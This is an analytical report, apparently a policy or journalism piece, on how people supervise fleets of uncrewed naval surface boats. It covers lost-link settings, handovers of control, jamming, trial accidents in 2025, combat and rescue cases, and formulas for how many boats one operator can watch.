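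Each boat reports its position, faults, fuel and contacts back along the same route, first to the watch and then to the officer who gave the order. After the run, someone should compare the watch log with the boat's own data. If the operator logged a stop order at 14:06 and the boat recorded receiving it at 14:09, the link caused the delay, so retraining the operator will not fix it.

### A watch in Gdynia

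Division 32 ran its BALTOPS boats from an unmanned-operations centre in Gdynia, Poland. Robotics warfare specialists, a new enlisted trade in the Navy, operated and maintained the boats under the division's commanding officer, Lieutenant Sarah Weinstein. On 9 June one of the specialists, Thomas Delarosa, plotted a GARC's path from the centre during a live-fire exercise with two German corvettes and a Finnish frigate, according to DVIDS's *USVDIV-32 conducts live fire exercise with NATO forces* (2026).

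Three trainee officers, Quinn, Bartram and Nicholas, describe their training in *Midshipmen at BALTOPS 2026*. They spent a few days watching and asking questions, then practised in simulations on Lattice, the control software made by the American firm Anduril. Anduril representatives taught them, including on a new update. They stood watch under instruction, first as log keepers and then as operators, and controlled a GARC for several hours in rough seas while allied ships manoeuvred around it. A Wirtualna Polska reporter aboard a British patrol vessel for a GARC attack described gusting wind, driving rain and waves of a metre and a half in *Tak wygląda nowa wojna na morzu. Amerykanie testują ją na Bałtyku* (2026).

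Much of the work took place away from the screens. The operations team ran its own checks before and after each run. Sailors searched for parts to repair a Starlink satellite terminal, and they lifted the boats into the water by crane because the port had few facilities for launching them. The trainees also practised using a British vessel to tow a GARC, as is done when a boat receives an order but cannot carry it out. The account, published by the US military, is enthusiastic and says more about repairs than about mistakes on watch, but it makes clear that a watch team depends on mechanics at the pier and on a supplier's staff in the room.

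In 2020 Captain Hank Adams, who then led the Navy's Surface Development Squadron One, told a conference that he was about to set up what he believed was the first operations centre ashore manned by fleet sailors. The centre, in San Diego, would control one large Overlord prototype around the clock on a voyage of several weeks. USNI News reported that Adams had signed standing orders for the watch and drawn up a qualification standard, because neither existed. Junior officers who knew ship-handling and the collision rules would stand the watch with senior enlisted sailors, next to the programmers who wrote the control software. Adams wanted to learn what the screens should show and how many people the watch needed. By 2026 trained specialists were handling several small boats, but the company's staff were still in the building.

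### Delay, thin links, jamming and false positions

A remote operator always sees the boat's situation after a delay. A communications satellite in high orbit sits about 36,000 kilometres up, so an order and its reply travel at least 144,000 kilometres, which takes about half a second at the speed of light. A boat doing 35 knots moves nine metres in that time. Low-orbit networks such as Starlink greatly shorten the distance, but compressing video and routing it through ground stations add further delay, and the operator still needs time to react. Because of these delays, someone nearby or the boat's software has to handle close-quarters steering.

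Because bandwidth is limited, the watch will usually see most of its boats as symbols on a chart and receive video from only one or two. If a usable video feed needs two megabits a second, ten boats with one camera each need 20. A 200-byte position report every ten seconds needs only 160 bits a second, so one video feed uses as much capacity as the position reports of 12,500 boats. The software on each boat selects which images are worth sending, and the watch officer judges a contact from that selection. IMO asks civilian operators to rank their data in advance, so that the most important data gets through when capacity falls.

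The US Navy met this limit in April 2025, during tests in California with several boats and drone aircraft. "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load," the Navy concluded in its safety report, according to *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters story published by Marine Link. The Navy also faulted Silvus radios and a Viasat network system. In August, a worldwide Starlink outage stopped two dozen boats off the Californian coast for almost an hour. Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that a cheap network available everywhere is worth the risk. His argument is reasonable for trials and peacetime patrols but weaker for wartime, because one fault stopped every boat in the test, whereas IMO expects even a cargo ship's connection to survive any single failure.

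Local radio is an alternative, but the curve of the earth limits its range. A ship's aerial 25 metres above the water can reach a boat's aerial at two metres from about 14 nautical miles away. Between two such boats, the range is about six nautical miles. A drone aircraft can relay the signal further, but it adds another machine to keep in the air.

Jamming drowns out a signal with noise at the receiver. A jammer near the boat may block incoming orders while the boat's reports still reach the control station, so the watch officer can see the boat doing something wrong but cannot stop it. A jammer near the control station may block the reports instead, so the boat still receives orders but its operators cannot confirm that it has. Commanders may also choose to stop transmitting, because an enemy can trace a transmission to the vessel that sent it.

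False position signals are worse in one respect, because the link still works and nothing appears to be broken. An enemy transmits imitation satellite-navigation signals slightly stronger than the real ones, and the boat calculates that it is, say, three miles west of its true position. It reports that false position, so the operator's chart shows it on track while it crosses into another country's waters. Defences compare the satellite fix with a radar outline of the coast, a depth reading or a gyroscope-based estimate, and a disagreement should raise an alarm.

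### Continue, loiter, return or stop

A boat and its control station typically exchange a short signal every few seconds. If the boat receives nothing for a set time, it begins its lost-link behaviour. A very short wait will make a boat abandon its patrol whenever a big wave blocks its aerial, but during a ten-minute wait a boat at 35 knots covers nearly six nautical miles before it reacts.

A boat that loses its link can continue the mission. This suits a surveillance patrol in open water, where an hour without contact changes little, and it means an enemy can't defeat the boat just by jamming it. But the boat's order may be out of date. If the officer in Gdynia cancelled the mock attack because a ferry had strayed into the area, boats that had lost contact and were set to continue would still head towards the frigate. This setting therefore needs an expiry time, after which the boat does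 something else.

Loitering keeps the boat near where its operators will look for it, which helps if the link soon returns. But if a jammer caused the loss, the boat will circle inside the jammed area, using up fuel and presenting a predictable target. The word "loiter" is also vague. *PEO USC Science and Technology Directorate Portfolio and UMAA Overview* (Wilhelm, 2023), a US Navy briefing on software standards, lists separate commands for hovering, drifting, keeping station and running a racetrack pattern, and each leaves a boat in a different place an hour later.

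Returning can take a boat out of the jamming and preserve it for later use. It can also lead an enemy to the base or ship that launched it, and a boat with a false position will return to the wrong place. If all two dozen boats in the August outage had been set to return to one rendezvous, they would have converged on it at the same time with nobody able to direct them.

Stopping is the simplest response to program, and near a pier it is often the most cautious. In a shipping lane, though, a stopped boat is an obstacle, and an unlit one if its lights have failed. A two-knot current will carry it two nautical miles in an hour, and another vessel can tow it away. Stopping can also cause technical faults. In 2020 Commander Rob Patchin, who led the Navy's underwater drone squadron, told the same conference as Adams that one of his test vehicles had developed navigation errors because his sailors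 had stopped it at anchor and its builders had expected it to keep moving.

IMO lets a ship's designers and operators choose what it does when the link fails. It calls this behaviour a "fallback state" and wants them to define it in advance, test it and show that it will not endanger other people. A ship may have several fallback states, provided that its documents make any order of priority clear. Navies would do well to allow several too, because no single behaviour is right for a whole voyage. In the mock attack, a boat could sensibly break off at once, turn away from the frigate, wait a mile off for 20 minutes and then go home by a planned route. A slow surveillance boat in mid-ocean could carry on until its next scheduled contact. For an armed boat, the plan must also state whether any permission to use force remains valid after the link fails.

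### Two controllers or none

Control of a boat can change hands several times in a day. On 13 June, a sailor from Division 32 stood aboard the British patrol vessel HMS Puncher in Gdynia and steered a GARC with a short-range controller before a swarm exercise with USS Mount Whitney (Grimnes Moreno, 2026, *USVDIV-32 and USS Mount Whitney (LCC 20) conduct a swarm*). Someone close by can judge the gap between a boat and a harbour wall far better than an operator watching delayed video. Further out, the boat is better controlled from the operations centre, so control has to pass from the nearby operator to the centre and back again.

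If both stations have control, one operator may order a turn to port while the other orders starboard. If neither does, each may assume that the other is watching. Maritime UK's *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* includes a boat recovery checklist that requires the team to settle beforehand whether the support party or the main control centre has control. IMO is stricter and wants equipment that prevents two places from exercising control at once, shows both on board and ashore which place has it, and maintains control during the change.

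In a sound handover, the new station first receives the plan, the limits, the boat's faults and the nearby contacts, without sending orders. The new operator confirms that she understands the situation, the old operator offers control and she accepts. The boat then switches to taking orders only from the new station and confirms the switch to both stations. The old operator keeps watching until that confirmation arrives.

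The boat has to keep the deciding entry for which station has control, because the two stations cannot settle this by messages alone. If the first station sends "you have control" and hears nothing, its operator cannot tell whether the message or the reply was lost. Adding another acknowledgement does not help, because whoever sends the last message still cannot know whether it arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem. With a single entry on the boat, there is never more than one controller, even when an operator is briefly wrong about who it is. If the boat then stops hearing from the listed station, it begins its lost-link behaviour, so the lack of a controller is soon noticed.

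A console can pass from one operator to another without a change of command. The IMO allows a civilian ship to have several masters during one voyage, but only one at a time. The incoming master must have time to understand the situation before taking responsibility, which an emergency may not allow.

### The controlling ship is lost

Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* appeared in autumn 2026, after the Navy announced that the Theodore Roosevelt's strike group had sailed with a USV. The Navy did not say which vessel it was or what it carried. Admiral Caudle had said a week earlier that it would be much harder to repeat what drones achieved in Ukraine across 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific. At that distance, a replacement controller may be far beyond radio range.

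In a hypothetical but plausible case, a destroyer has tactical control of ten boats watching the approaches to a strait. The task force headquarters ashore has lent it the boats and keeps operational control. Seven boats have satellite terminals, and the other three depend on the destroyer's radio. At 02:10 a missile hits the destroyer, which stops transmitting. Nobody ashore knows whether it has sunk or only lost its aerials.

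The task force's operations centre should take over first. It already holds the higher level of authority, so it can take back the control it delegated without asking an admiral. A second destroyer 60 miles away is next on the list. It could eventually get close enough to reach the three radio-only boats, but at 02:10 its crew is probably dealing with missiles too. The boats' home squadron in California can lend operators and give technical advice, but it has no authority over the patrol. If the strike group had a robotic and autonomous systems commander, the list would also need a deputy for that officer, preferably on another ship.

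The shore team can take over only if it already has the current plan, the boundaries, each boat's fuel state, faults and lost-link settings, the codes that let each boat accept a new controller, and a list of the permissions in force. If the destroyer sent a copy of this information every ten minutes and the last one left at 02:00, the seven boats with satellite links can correct it by reporting in, but the other three cannot. At a patrol speed of nine knots, each of those three could be anywhere within six miles of its last recorded position by 02:40, unless the team can predict where it went from its lost-link settings. The copy should include the watch log, because a chart alone would not show that the destroyer's officer had already identified the trawler near boat six and dismissed it.

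Those lost-link settings may be dangerous, because "return" often means returning to the ship that launched the boat. In this case, three boats would head in the dark for a burning destroyer, with survivors possibly in the water and an enemy still aiming at the ship. Any boat under a ship's control should instead return to a fixed position well clear of the ship.

The task force commander then orders the change, and the boats cancel the destroyer's codes. Otherwise, if the destroyer's crew got an aerial working again at 03:00, the boats could have two controllers, one of them with an outdated picture. Cancelling the codes is essential if an enemy might have boarded the destroyer. IMO takes a similar approach to a control centre compromised by intruders. It calls for isolating the centre, putting the ship in a fallback state or under another station, and restoring contact only after someone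 has verified that the centre is secure.

Some permissions should lapse when the destroyer goes silent. These include permission to follow a contact out of the patrol area, to go closer than usual to a foreign coast, or to work near the destroyer's helicopter. Any permission the captain gave to use a weapon should also lapse until someone with the proper authority gives it again. Each of these permissions depended on one officer's view of the situation and ability to order the boat to stop what it was doing. The boats should keep their permission to avoid collisions, send reports, record what they detect and follow their lost-link plan.

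Having permissions lapse automatically when the officer who gave them is lost seems safer than letting them continue, but it means an attacker can sideline ten boats by hitting one ship. This is a serious drawback for boats that are defending something. The lapse need last only until the next person on the list renews the permission, which could take a couple of minutes if that person has been following the patrol. Navies can shorten the gap by keeping a deputy informed. The shore team must also decide whether to send the nearest boat to look for survivors, as Task Force 59 did with a Corsair for the helicopter crew in June. Meanwhile, its watchstanders have seven more boats to supervise in addition to their existing ones.

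### Boats from different makers

The example assumed that the shore team's software could control all ten boats. In Gdynia, Division 32 and Task Force 66 had at least four types between them: the GARC, the Kraken K3 Scout, the Mako and the LightFish. Boats of different types can need different consoles even if they handle alike. Weinstein told Keenan that the various USVs are "all very similar", which may be true of their handling and upkeep.

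Wilhelm explained that without shared standards, engineers build a separate solution for every combination of vehicle, payload and control system. Four types of boat, five payloads and three control systems would need 60 solutions. If each item conforms to one common standard, there are only 12 pieces of work, one for each item. The Navy already intended to use common planning and control across the uncrewed vessels of its main maritime programme office, according to a briefing published by the Defense Standardization Program (2020). Three years later, Wilhelm still described one-off solutions as current practice.

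The Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA) standardises how programs on board a boat exchange information, such as a waypoint, a rudder angle or a fuel level. A separate project, the Common Control System, covers the operator's side. UMAA supplies definitions and leaves companies to write the software. Wilhelm's slides describe it as "NOT 'plug and play'", so engineers still have to make two compliant products work together. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, calls UMAA both a solution and a challenge for small boats, presumably because the work of complying is a bigger burden for a cheap boat than for a ship.

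Other standards cover messages between forces. Open Arsenal's *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)* documents a set of common messages for vehicles on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere. Programmes can choose to adopt only the messages they need, which keeps costs down. However, two systems could both follow the standard and still lack a message that a handover requires.

NATO's candidate standard is STANAG 4817, a draft agreement on controlling uncrewed vehicles of every kind. In the Baltic in June 2025, an alliance experiment used its formats to send positions and contacts from surface and underwater drones into NATO's shared picture, according to Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO’s MUS jigsaw* (2025). NATO's maritime research centre, CMRE, was still working from a draft when it published *Maritime Unmanned Systems Enablers* (2026), but during large exercises off Portugal it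 has connected more than 200 vehicles and sensors through a network that complies with the draft. At the 2025 exercise off Portugal, Ukraine's DELTA system coordinated over 100 uncrewed platforms for the side playing the enemy and was confirmed to be compatible with the latest NATO standard, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukrainian DELTA became the main command system during NATO exercises*.

Connecting a boat can mean anything from showing it on a map to steering it. The Baltic experiment mostly demonstrated the sharing of positions, which is the easy part. Taking over another navy's boat requires the boat's codes and limits, and its owner's consent. *Interoperability of Armed Forces Unmanned Systems* describes a European research project that proposed a standard control station for several kinds of vehicle, with a controlled handover to other stations. Even with a common console, the owner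 would still have to consent.

Makers also have to agree on what the words in a message mean. If the shore team orders ten boats to loiter, one maker's boats may run a racetrack pattern while another's switch off their engines and drift. Every boat has received and accepted the order correctly, but an hour later half of them may be somewhere the team did not intend.

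## What have trials, deployments and combat shown about human control?

The sinking of a warship shows that a drone boat worked, but little about how people controlled it. Ten operators steering ten boats could have sunk the ship, or one operator supervising them all. Understanding the control arrangements requires knowing who was at the console, where they sat, what the software did by itself and how often somebody had to intervene. Governments and manufacturers tend to publish the outcome and withhold most of the rest, which limits what other navies can learn even from Ukraine's campaign in the Black Sea.

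### Ukraine's raids

In October 2022 Ukrainian boats attacked the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, and reportedly damaged the frigate Admiral Makarov and the minesweeper Ivan Golubets. Magura V5s reportedly sank three ships in 2024, the corvette Ivanovets, the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov and the patrol ship Sergey Kotov. *From technology to law* draws this list from public reports, and much of what the press knew came from Ukraine's own announcements. Ukraine has good reason to publicise its hits but none to publicise the boats that broke down or lost their signal on the way. Still, the overall effect is not seriously in doubt, and a Reuters report published in Dawn, *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), credits the boats with effectively neutralising Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

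Reuters describes the boats as primarily remote-controlled. The operators came from Group 13 or the SBU. Ukraine has released video from the boats' cameras, and the footage of the final approach is consistent with a person steering until the end. It does not show how many people were in the control room, or whether an operator whose boat had sunk could take over another.

The satellite link was a weak point from the start. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes an attempt in September 2022 in which explosive boats heading for the Russian fleet lost their Starlink connection near Crimea. Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off the coverage. He later corrected this, saying that Starlink had not been active there and that Musk had refused an urgent request to activate it. In either case, the operators lost control of the boats where a private company's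 coverage ended. The raid on Sevastopol came only weeks later, so Ukraine evidently found a link that reached far enough.

Media reports in 2025 credited the Maguras with shooting down two aircraft, the helicopter, which was a Mi-8, and a Su-30SM fighter. A newer type, the V7, reportedly shot down the fighter. These claims also came from Ukraine. If they are true, the operator and the machine divided the work differently than in attacks on ships. An operator steering towards an anchored ship has minutes to correct a mistake, but a jet flying at 400 knots covers about 100 metres in half a second, roughly the delay on a link through a high-orbit satellite. Nobody could aim a gun well with that delay. The boats reportedly fired heat-seeking missiles, which guide themselves after launch, so presumably a person chose only the target and when to fire.

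The raids are strong evidence that small groups of remotely steered boats can defeat crewed warships, but weak evidence about running a fleet. A raid lasts a night or two, and a boat that hits its target does not return, so operators do not have to hand it over to a new watch or detect faults that develop over days at sea, such as a failing pump.

Ukraine can also tolerate poor control better than the US Navy can. Its boats cost close to $250,000 each, according to Reuters, while an American one can cost up to a few million dollars. If two boats out of ten lose contact during a raid, the other eight may still sink their target. On a peacetime patrol, two missing boats endanger shipping, and someone has to find them.

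The US Navy wants software to do much more of the work than it does in Ukraine's boats, but Admiral Trinque told the senators that he wanted to keep the accountability of command at sea. Reuters says the United States wants swarms that can move "without human command", which overstates the Navy's position, at least as Trinque described it. The Navy's 2025 trials off California showed how difficult it was to have software do more of the work.

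### Thirty boats that would not take orders

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Lattice, the Anduril software that trainees later used in Gdynia. The boats rejected their inputs, automatically idled and became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Military staff towed them ashore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m., according to a Wall Street Journal passage reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same investigation, reports that more than a dozen boats idled.

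Idling was probably a built-in safety response, since a boat that receives an input it cannot accept does less harm by stopping than by continuing. But more than a dozen boats idled at once in the same stretch of water, and the people on watch evidently had no quick way to restart them.

The reported cause was the software configuration. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted it immediately. They did not mention operator error in their warning, but they cited continual violations of security and safety rules and accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military.

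The Navy said that it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied that it does "fail … a lot", that the reported failures were a tiny fraction of thousands of tests, and that its competitors had supplied the stories. The company has a point about the numbers, since some failures are to be expected in thousands of tests, but the number of boats that fail together matters more to a watch team than the proportion of tests that fail. Most teams could not deal with a dozen breakdowns in one evening, although the same number spread over a dozen days would be routine maintenance.

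### A boat under tow

The accident on 23 June 2025 began before the test had started. Support boats were towing GARCs out of Channel Islands Harbor, near the Navy's base at Port Hueneme, with the GARCs' engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off. Some GARCs ran software from Anduril and others ran a system from the defence contractor L3Harris. One of the L3Harris boats suddenly surged forward. Still attached to its towline, it swerved back and forth across the bow of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The GARC then turned and came back towards him at speed. Another captain steered his boat between them, and a third towboat picked the man up. The accident and rescue took three minutes, according to Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, as excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026).

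DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who said soon afterwards that the boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The spokesperson did not respond when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. According to Manson, safety investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that unlocked the boat's autonomy mode. In that mode the boat had to keep 80 metres away from every other object, which was impossible on a short towline. This probably explains why it swerved wildly, but why it then headed back towards the capsized towboat remains unclear.

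The operator's slip started the accident, but it could do harm only because of how other people had designed the software and planned the tow. The software let a single message from the dock release the lock, and it applied the 80-metre rule to a boat under tow. The tow procedure put a man at the other end of the towline with no way to take control of the boat behind him. L3Harris said that the operator was not its employee, which matters for blame but does not change these causes.

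The Navy halted the activity for a safety review. Engineers later added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands of this kind, and made the boats display their mode prominently. Competing companies were also to begin sharing safety lessons. The display gives the towboat captain some warning, and the button means that a message from the dock alone can no longer release the lock. Neither change seems to let him stop a boat that has already started moving, although he is the person closest to it and the most likely to be hurt.

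### A collision between two companies' boats

In July a boat stopped unexpectedly during another Navy test. While officials were dealing with its software fault, a second boat ran into its starboard side, shot over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash and published them in August. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) judged from the boats' appearance that the stationary one was a Saronic Corsair and the moving one a GARC, which had hit a wave and reared up just before the impact.

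The software fault explains why the Corsair stopped but not why the GARC failed to avoid it. GARCs can run by themselves or under remote control, and the video does not show whether software or a person was steering. An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The source described the two accidents together, so it is hard to tell which faults caused which accident.

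This kind of communication breakdown is troubling because an operator's stop order may have to pass through both sets of software. If one accepts the order but the other never receives it, the console could show the boat as stopped while it is still doing 30 knots. This is only a possible explanation for what happened in July, but it is a known hazard whenever one company's software drives another company's boat, and the Navy is deliberately buying from several companies.

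The officials were also focused on the boat that had broken down. One faulty boat can easily distract everyone from the boats still running. A standing rule to stop every nearby boat as soon as one fails might have prevented the collision, provided the boats received the order.

After the crash, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, two people told Reuters. L3Harris says it stands behind its product. The pause does not prove that its software caused the collision, because L3Harris was one of several firms supplying software for the boats.

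Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Reuters that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats could and could not do. Trials are meant to teach it this. The record of these three failures is uneven, however, because it depends heavily on leaks, anonymous sources and a sailors' report that the Navy had not meant to publicise. Trials that went smoothly were unlikely to make the news.

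### A rescue off Oman

At about 3 a.m. on 9 June 2026, a US Army Apache helicopter with two men aboard went down near the coast of Oman. President Trump said Iranian forces had brought it down, but US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, initially gave no cause. Task Force 59 sent an uncrewed Corsair, a type it had used in the region only since late March. The Corsair carried the men to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. Central Command said the rescue took about two hours, according to MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026).

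Al-Monitor's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* (2026) reports that, according to military officials, an operator remotely piloted the boat in this first known sea rescue by a drone boat. That was surely the right arrangement. Bringing a 24-foot boat alongside two men in the water before dawn requires continual small judgements about waves, speed and the position of the propeller or water jet. The usual instruction to keep clear of obstacles also conflicts with the need to approach the men.

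Saronic, the boat's manufacturer, says that a Corsair can identify, track and intercept a target by itself, even after losing communications. TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew* suggests that automatic tracking would have helped to find the men. It may well have, but the reporter inferred this from the company's claims, not from evidence of what happened that night. The rescue also did not test the claim about lost communications, because remote piloting requires a working link.

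The rescue is better evidence about the people. Captain Tim Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, said the task force chose the Corsair because it was close and capable. He told the Wall Street Journal, "We've practiced this scenario in exercises, but not quite necessarily like this." A trained team with a boat already in the area adapted a rehearsed procedure to a real emergency within two hours. The team could give one boat its full attention. If the operator had been watching nine other boats, someone else would have had to take those over, and the public accounts do not describe how Task Force 59 would have arranged this.

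### Attacks on an Iranian base

Five weeks later, on 13 July 2026 according to Janes, Central Command confirmed that American forces had used sea drones in combat. Janes reports that Corsairs had carried out several one-way attacks on an Iranian naval base. Manson writes that about a year earlier, in the summer of 2025, the people behind Replicator were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on any uncrewed vessel.

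The confirmation came from a belligerent's social media posts, and a successful strike on a base does not show how the boats were controlled. Because a base does not move, planners can enter its coordinates in advance. An operator can also steer the last mile by camera, or software can recognise a pier and aim for it, and the damage might look much the same. The attacks do show that American commanders now trust their control of small armed boats enough to use them against an enemy. As a test of supervision, the attacks resemble the Ukrainian raids, which were also short missions against known targets with no return journey.

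### Seahawk and the carrier

Seahawk's deployment is the first of these cases in which a navy has tried to keep an uncrewed vessel working alongside its main fighting ships for months. Seahawk was still a prototype when it left San Diego on 6 August 2025, and sailors from Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron One operated it with a Navy research centre, according to the Spanish news report *Primera vez, según Leidos*, published by OKDIARIO. Rear Admiral Alexander presided over its transfer to the fleet on 14 April 2026.

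Captain Miller said in January that Seahawk would join a carrier strike group and that medium USV deployments would begin within about a month (Fletcher, 2026, *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*). The carrier deployment did not begin until the autumn. That was still ahead of the goal of 2027 or 2028 that MarineLink's *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats* attributes to Admiral Michael Gilday, a former Chief of Naval Operations.

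Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, announced the deployment on 14 October, and a person familiar with the vessel identified it to Bloomberg as Seahawk. The start date is uncertain. According to Bloomberg's report, carried in The Straits Times as *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first*, the Theodore Roosevelt left San Diego in late September, while The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* gives 8 October. Leidos, which built Seahawk, had announced on 8 September, before either date, that the vessel was deployed with the group. The company was probably counting the preparations as part of the deployment. These included practice at refuelling Seahawk from the stern of the destroyer USS Chafee.

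Who controls Seahawk, and from where, is harder to establish. Leidos says that it operates within the strike group's communications and command arrangements. Bloomberg, citing a Leidos release, reports that Roosevelt personnel operated Seahawk that summer at RIMPAC, a large multinational exercise near Hawaii, which would suggest that the controls are on the carrier or one of its escorts. But ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* reports that, according to Leidos, Sea Hunter was the only medium USV at RIMPAC. The two statements conflict, and someone may have confused the sister ships. The control team's location matters because a team on a nearby escort can use a short-range radio and see the vessel directly, whereas a team in California would depend on satellites for everything.

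Seahawk's equipment is also unclear because the Navy has not disclosed its payload, as Shephard noted. Leidos delivered Seahawk unarmed in 2021 and does not say that it has weapons now, so Cao's invitation to imagine "having more guns out there" is better read as describing what the Navy would like in the future.

Leidos says Seahawk can follow the collision rules, steer around restricted areas and switch to another communications path if the main one fails, all without help. In testing, the vessel also sailed to its waypoints without GPS and stayed on course when it began using GPS again. These are the abilities a supervisor would most want, but the claims come from a company that was competing to sell the Navy its next medium vessels. The GPS test covered only a lost signal, not a false one, which is harder to notice.

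If the deployment goes well, it will show that a strike group can fuel and repair an uncrewed ship for months, give it useful work and keep it out of the carrier's way. Success would reassure admirals who are reluctant to have an uncrewed vessel manoeuvring near their ships. It would reveal little about how many people are needed to run a fleet of such vessels, since the strike group has thousands of people and one Seahawk.

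### Few people, many boats, many weeks

None of these cases shows a few people supervising dozens of boats for weeks, which is what the Navy's plans require. There is little public evidence on this, and most of it concerns either many boats operating for a short time or a few boats operating for a long time.

In two Navy tests off California in 2025, each with about two dozen or more boats, problems occurred across the group and operators could do little from their consoles. In May the boats rejected inputs, and in August a Starlink outage left two dozen adrift for almost an hour. NATO's exercises off Portugal have connected far more craft, but these can belong to many separate teams sharing the same network.

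Long missions have involved few vessels and many people. According to Leidos, Sea Hunter sailed more than 2,000 nautical miles on its own from Pearl Harbor to San Diego after RIMPAC. The 2024 deployment to the Indo-Pacific was longer but involved only four vessels, and a year later the Navy still had two detachments for five vessels.

In June 2025 engineers from a Navy research centre in South Carolina launched a single LightFish, a small surveillance boat, to cross the Atlantic. They wanted to prove that they could keep command and control of it throughout the crossing, including when it passed from one regional command's area to another's. The U.S. Navy describes the arrangement as "follow-the-sun", a term for passing work between teams in different time zones so that each works in its own daytime. This is a promising way to avoid tired operators on long missions, but it uses several teams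 to control one boat, and a large fleet needs each team to control several.

The biggest published total comes from Leidos, which says its software has safely run vessels for more than 14,000 hours and 200,000 nautical miles in over a decade. That is a substantial record for a few vessels and counts in favour of the navigation software, but it is small compared with what the Navy is planning. Thirty medium vessels, each at sea half the time, would log another 14,000 hours in less than six weeks. The total would also be more useful with a count of how often a person took over, because an hour can end safely even if a watch officer had to correct the software twice.

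Uncrewed craft of all kinds have for decades needed "many joysticks, many operators" for each system, according to MarineLink's August 2026 column *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats*. This is a burden on a ship, where every operator and technician needs a bunk and meals. The column presents a recent demonstration as a step away from that pattern. A demonstration can show that the software lets one person direct several craft, but only long deployments can show whether that person would still notice a drifting boat at 4 a.m. in the third week.

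The Navy could gather evidence about human control from its own squadrons. Stassis reported that Captain Miller expects squadrons based overseas to operate and maintain many of the vessels, with contractors doing the heavier repairs. Those squadrons could log how many boats each watch supervised, how often someone intervened, how long each boat was out of contact and which problems the watch missed at first. Publishing even a summary would give Congress a better basis for judging the planned fleet than another list of miles sailed, though the Navy will want to keep secret how many boats would overload a watch.

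## How many boats can one person supervise?

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can supervise effectively. Keeping 400 small boats at sea requires 120 operators a day if fan-out is ten, and 240 if it is five. In the early 2000s the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed a simple formula for estimating fan-out. It is still a good starting point, although it leaves out the hardest part of a watch, when several boats need help at the same time.

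### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long an operator can leave a boat alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring performance back to that level, which includes assessing the boat's situation, deciding what to do, sending an order and checking that the boat is carrying it out.

Suppose a boat runs acceptably for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. While it runs by itself, the operator has nine free minutes, enough to give nine other boats a minute each. Counting the first boat, that makes ten:

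fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 9/1 + 1 = 10

An engineer could raise fan-out to 19 either with software that lets each boat run unattended for 18 minutes or with a better console that cuts each intervention to 30 seconds.

The two times depend on the place and the task as well as the boat. In empty ocean, a surveillance boat might need one minute of attention an hour, for a fan-out of 60. In a strait full of fishing boats, it might need one minute of attention after every three minutes on its own, for a fan-out of four. Ten boats that one person could easily supervise in empty ocean would need three people in the strait. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the limit varies so widely with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour that a universal figure is impractical.

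Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, and her colleagues added the time a vehicle spends waiting for help. The operator may be busy with another vehicle, or may not have noticed the problem yet. A waiting boat is already performing below standard, so they counted the wait as part of the cost of each intervention:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With one minute of waiting per intervention, fan-out in the example falls to 9/2 + 1 = 5.5, or five whole boats. It has almost halved, even though the boats are just as capable and the operator works just as fast.

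### When several boats need help at once

Waiting time is hard to put into a formula because it depends on the number of boats, which the formula is supposed to find. The formula also uses averages, which don't show whether requests overlap. Ten boats that each need one minute of attention in every ten will exactly fill an operator's time, with no waiting, only if their requests arrive at even intervals.

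Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can handle irregular requests. In the table below, the averages are still nine minutes and one minute, but both times vary randomly. One operator helps the boats in the order of their requests.

| Boats | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help | Share of time three or more boats need attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 minutes | 5% |
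| 7 | 64% | 1.0 minute | 17% |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 minutes | 46% |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes | 90% |

With ten boats, the operator is free for a sixth of the watch, but the average boat waits twice as long for help as the help takes. A manager who looked only at the free time might add five more boats, which would raise the average wait above five minutes. For a one-minute wait, the model allows seven boats, compared with five under the corrected formula, because in the model the operator can help one boat while another waits.

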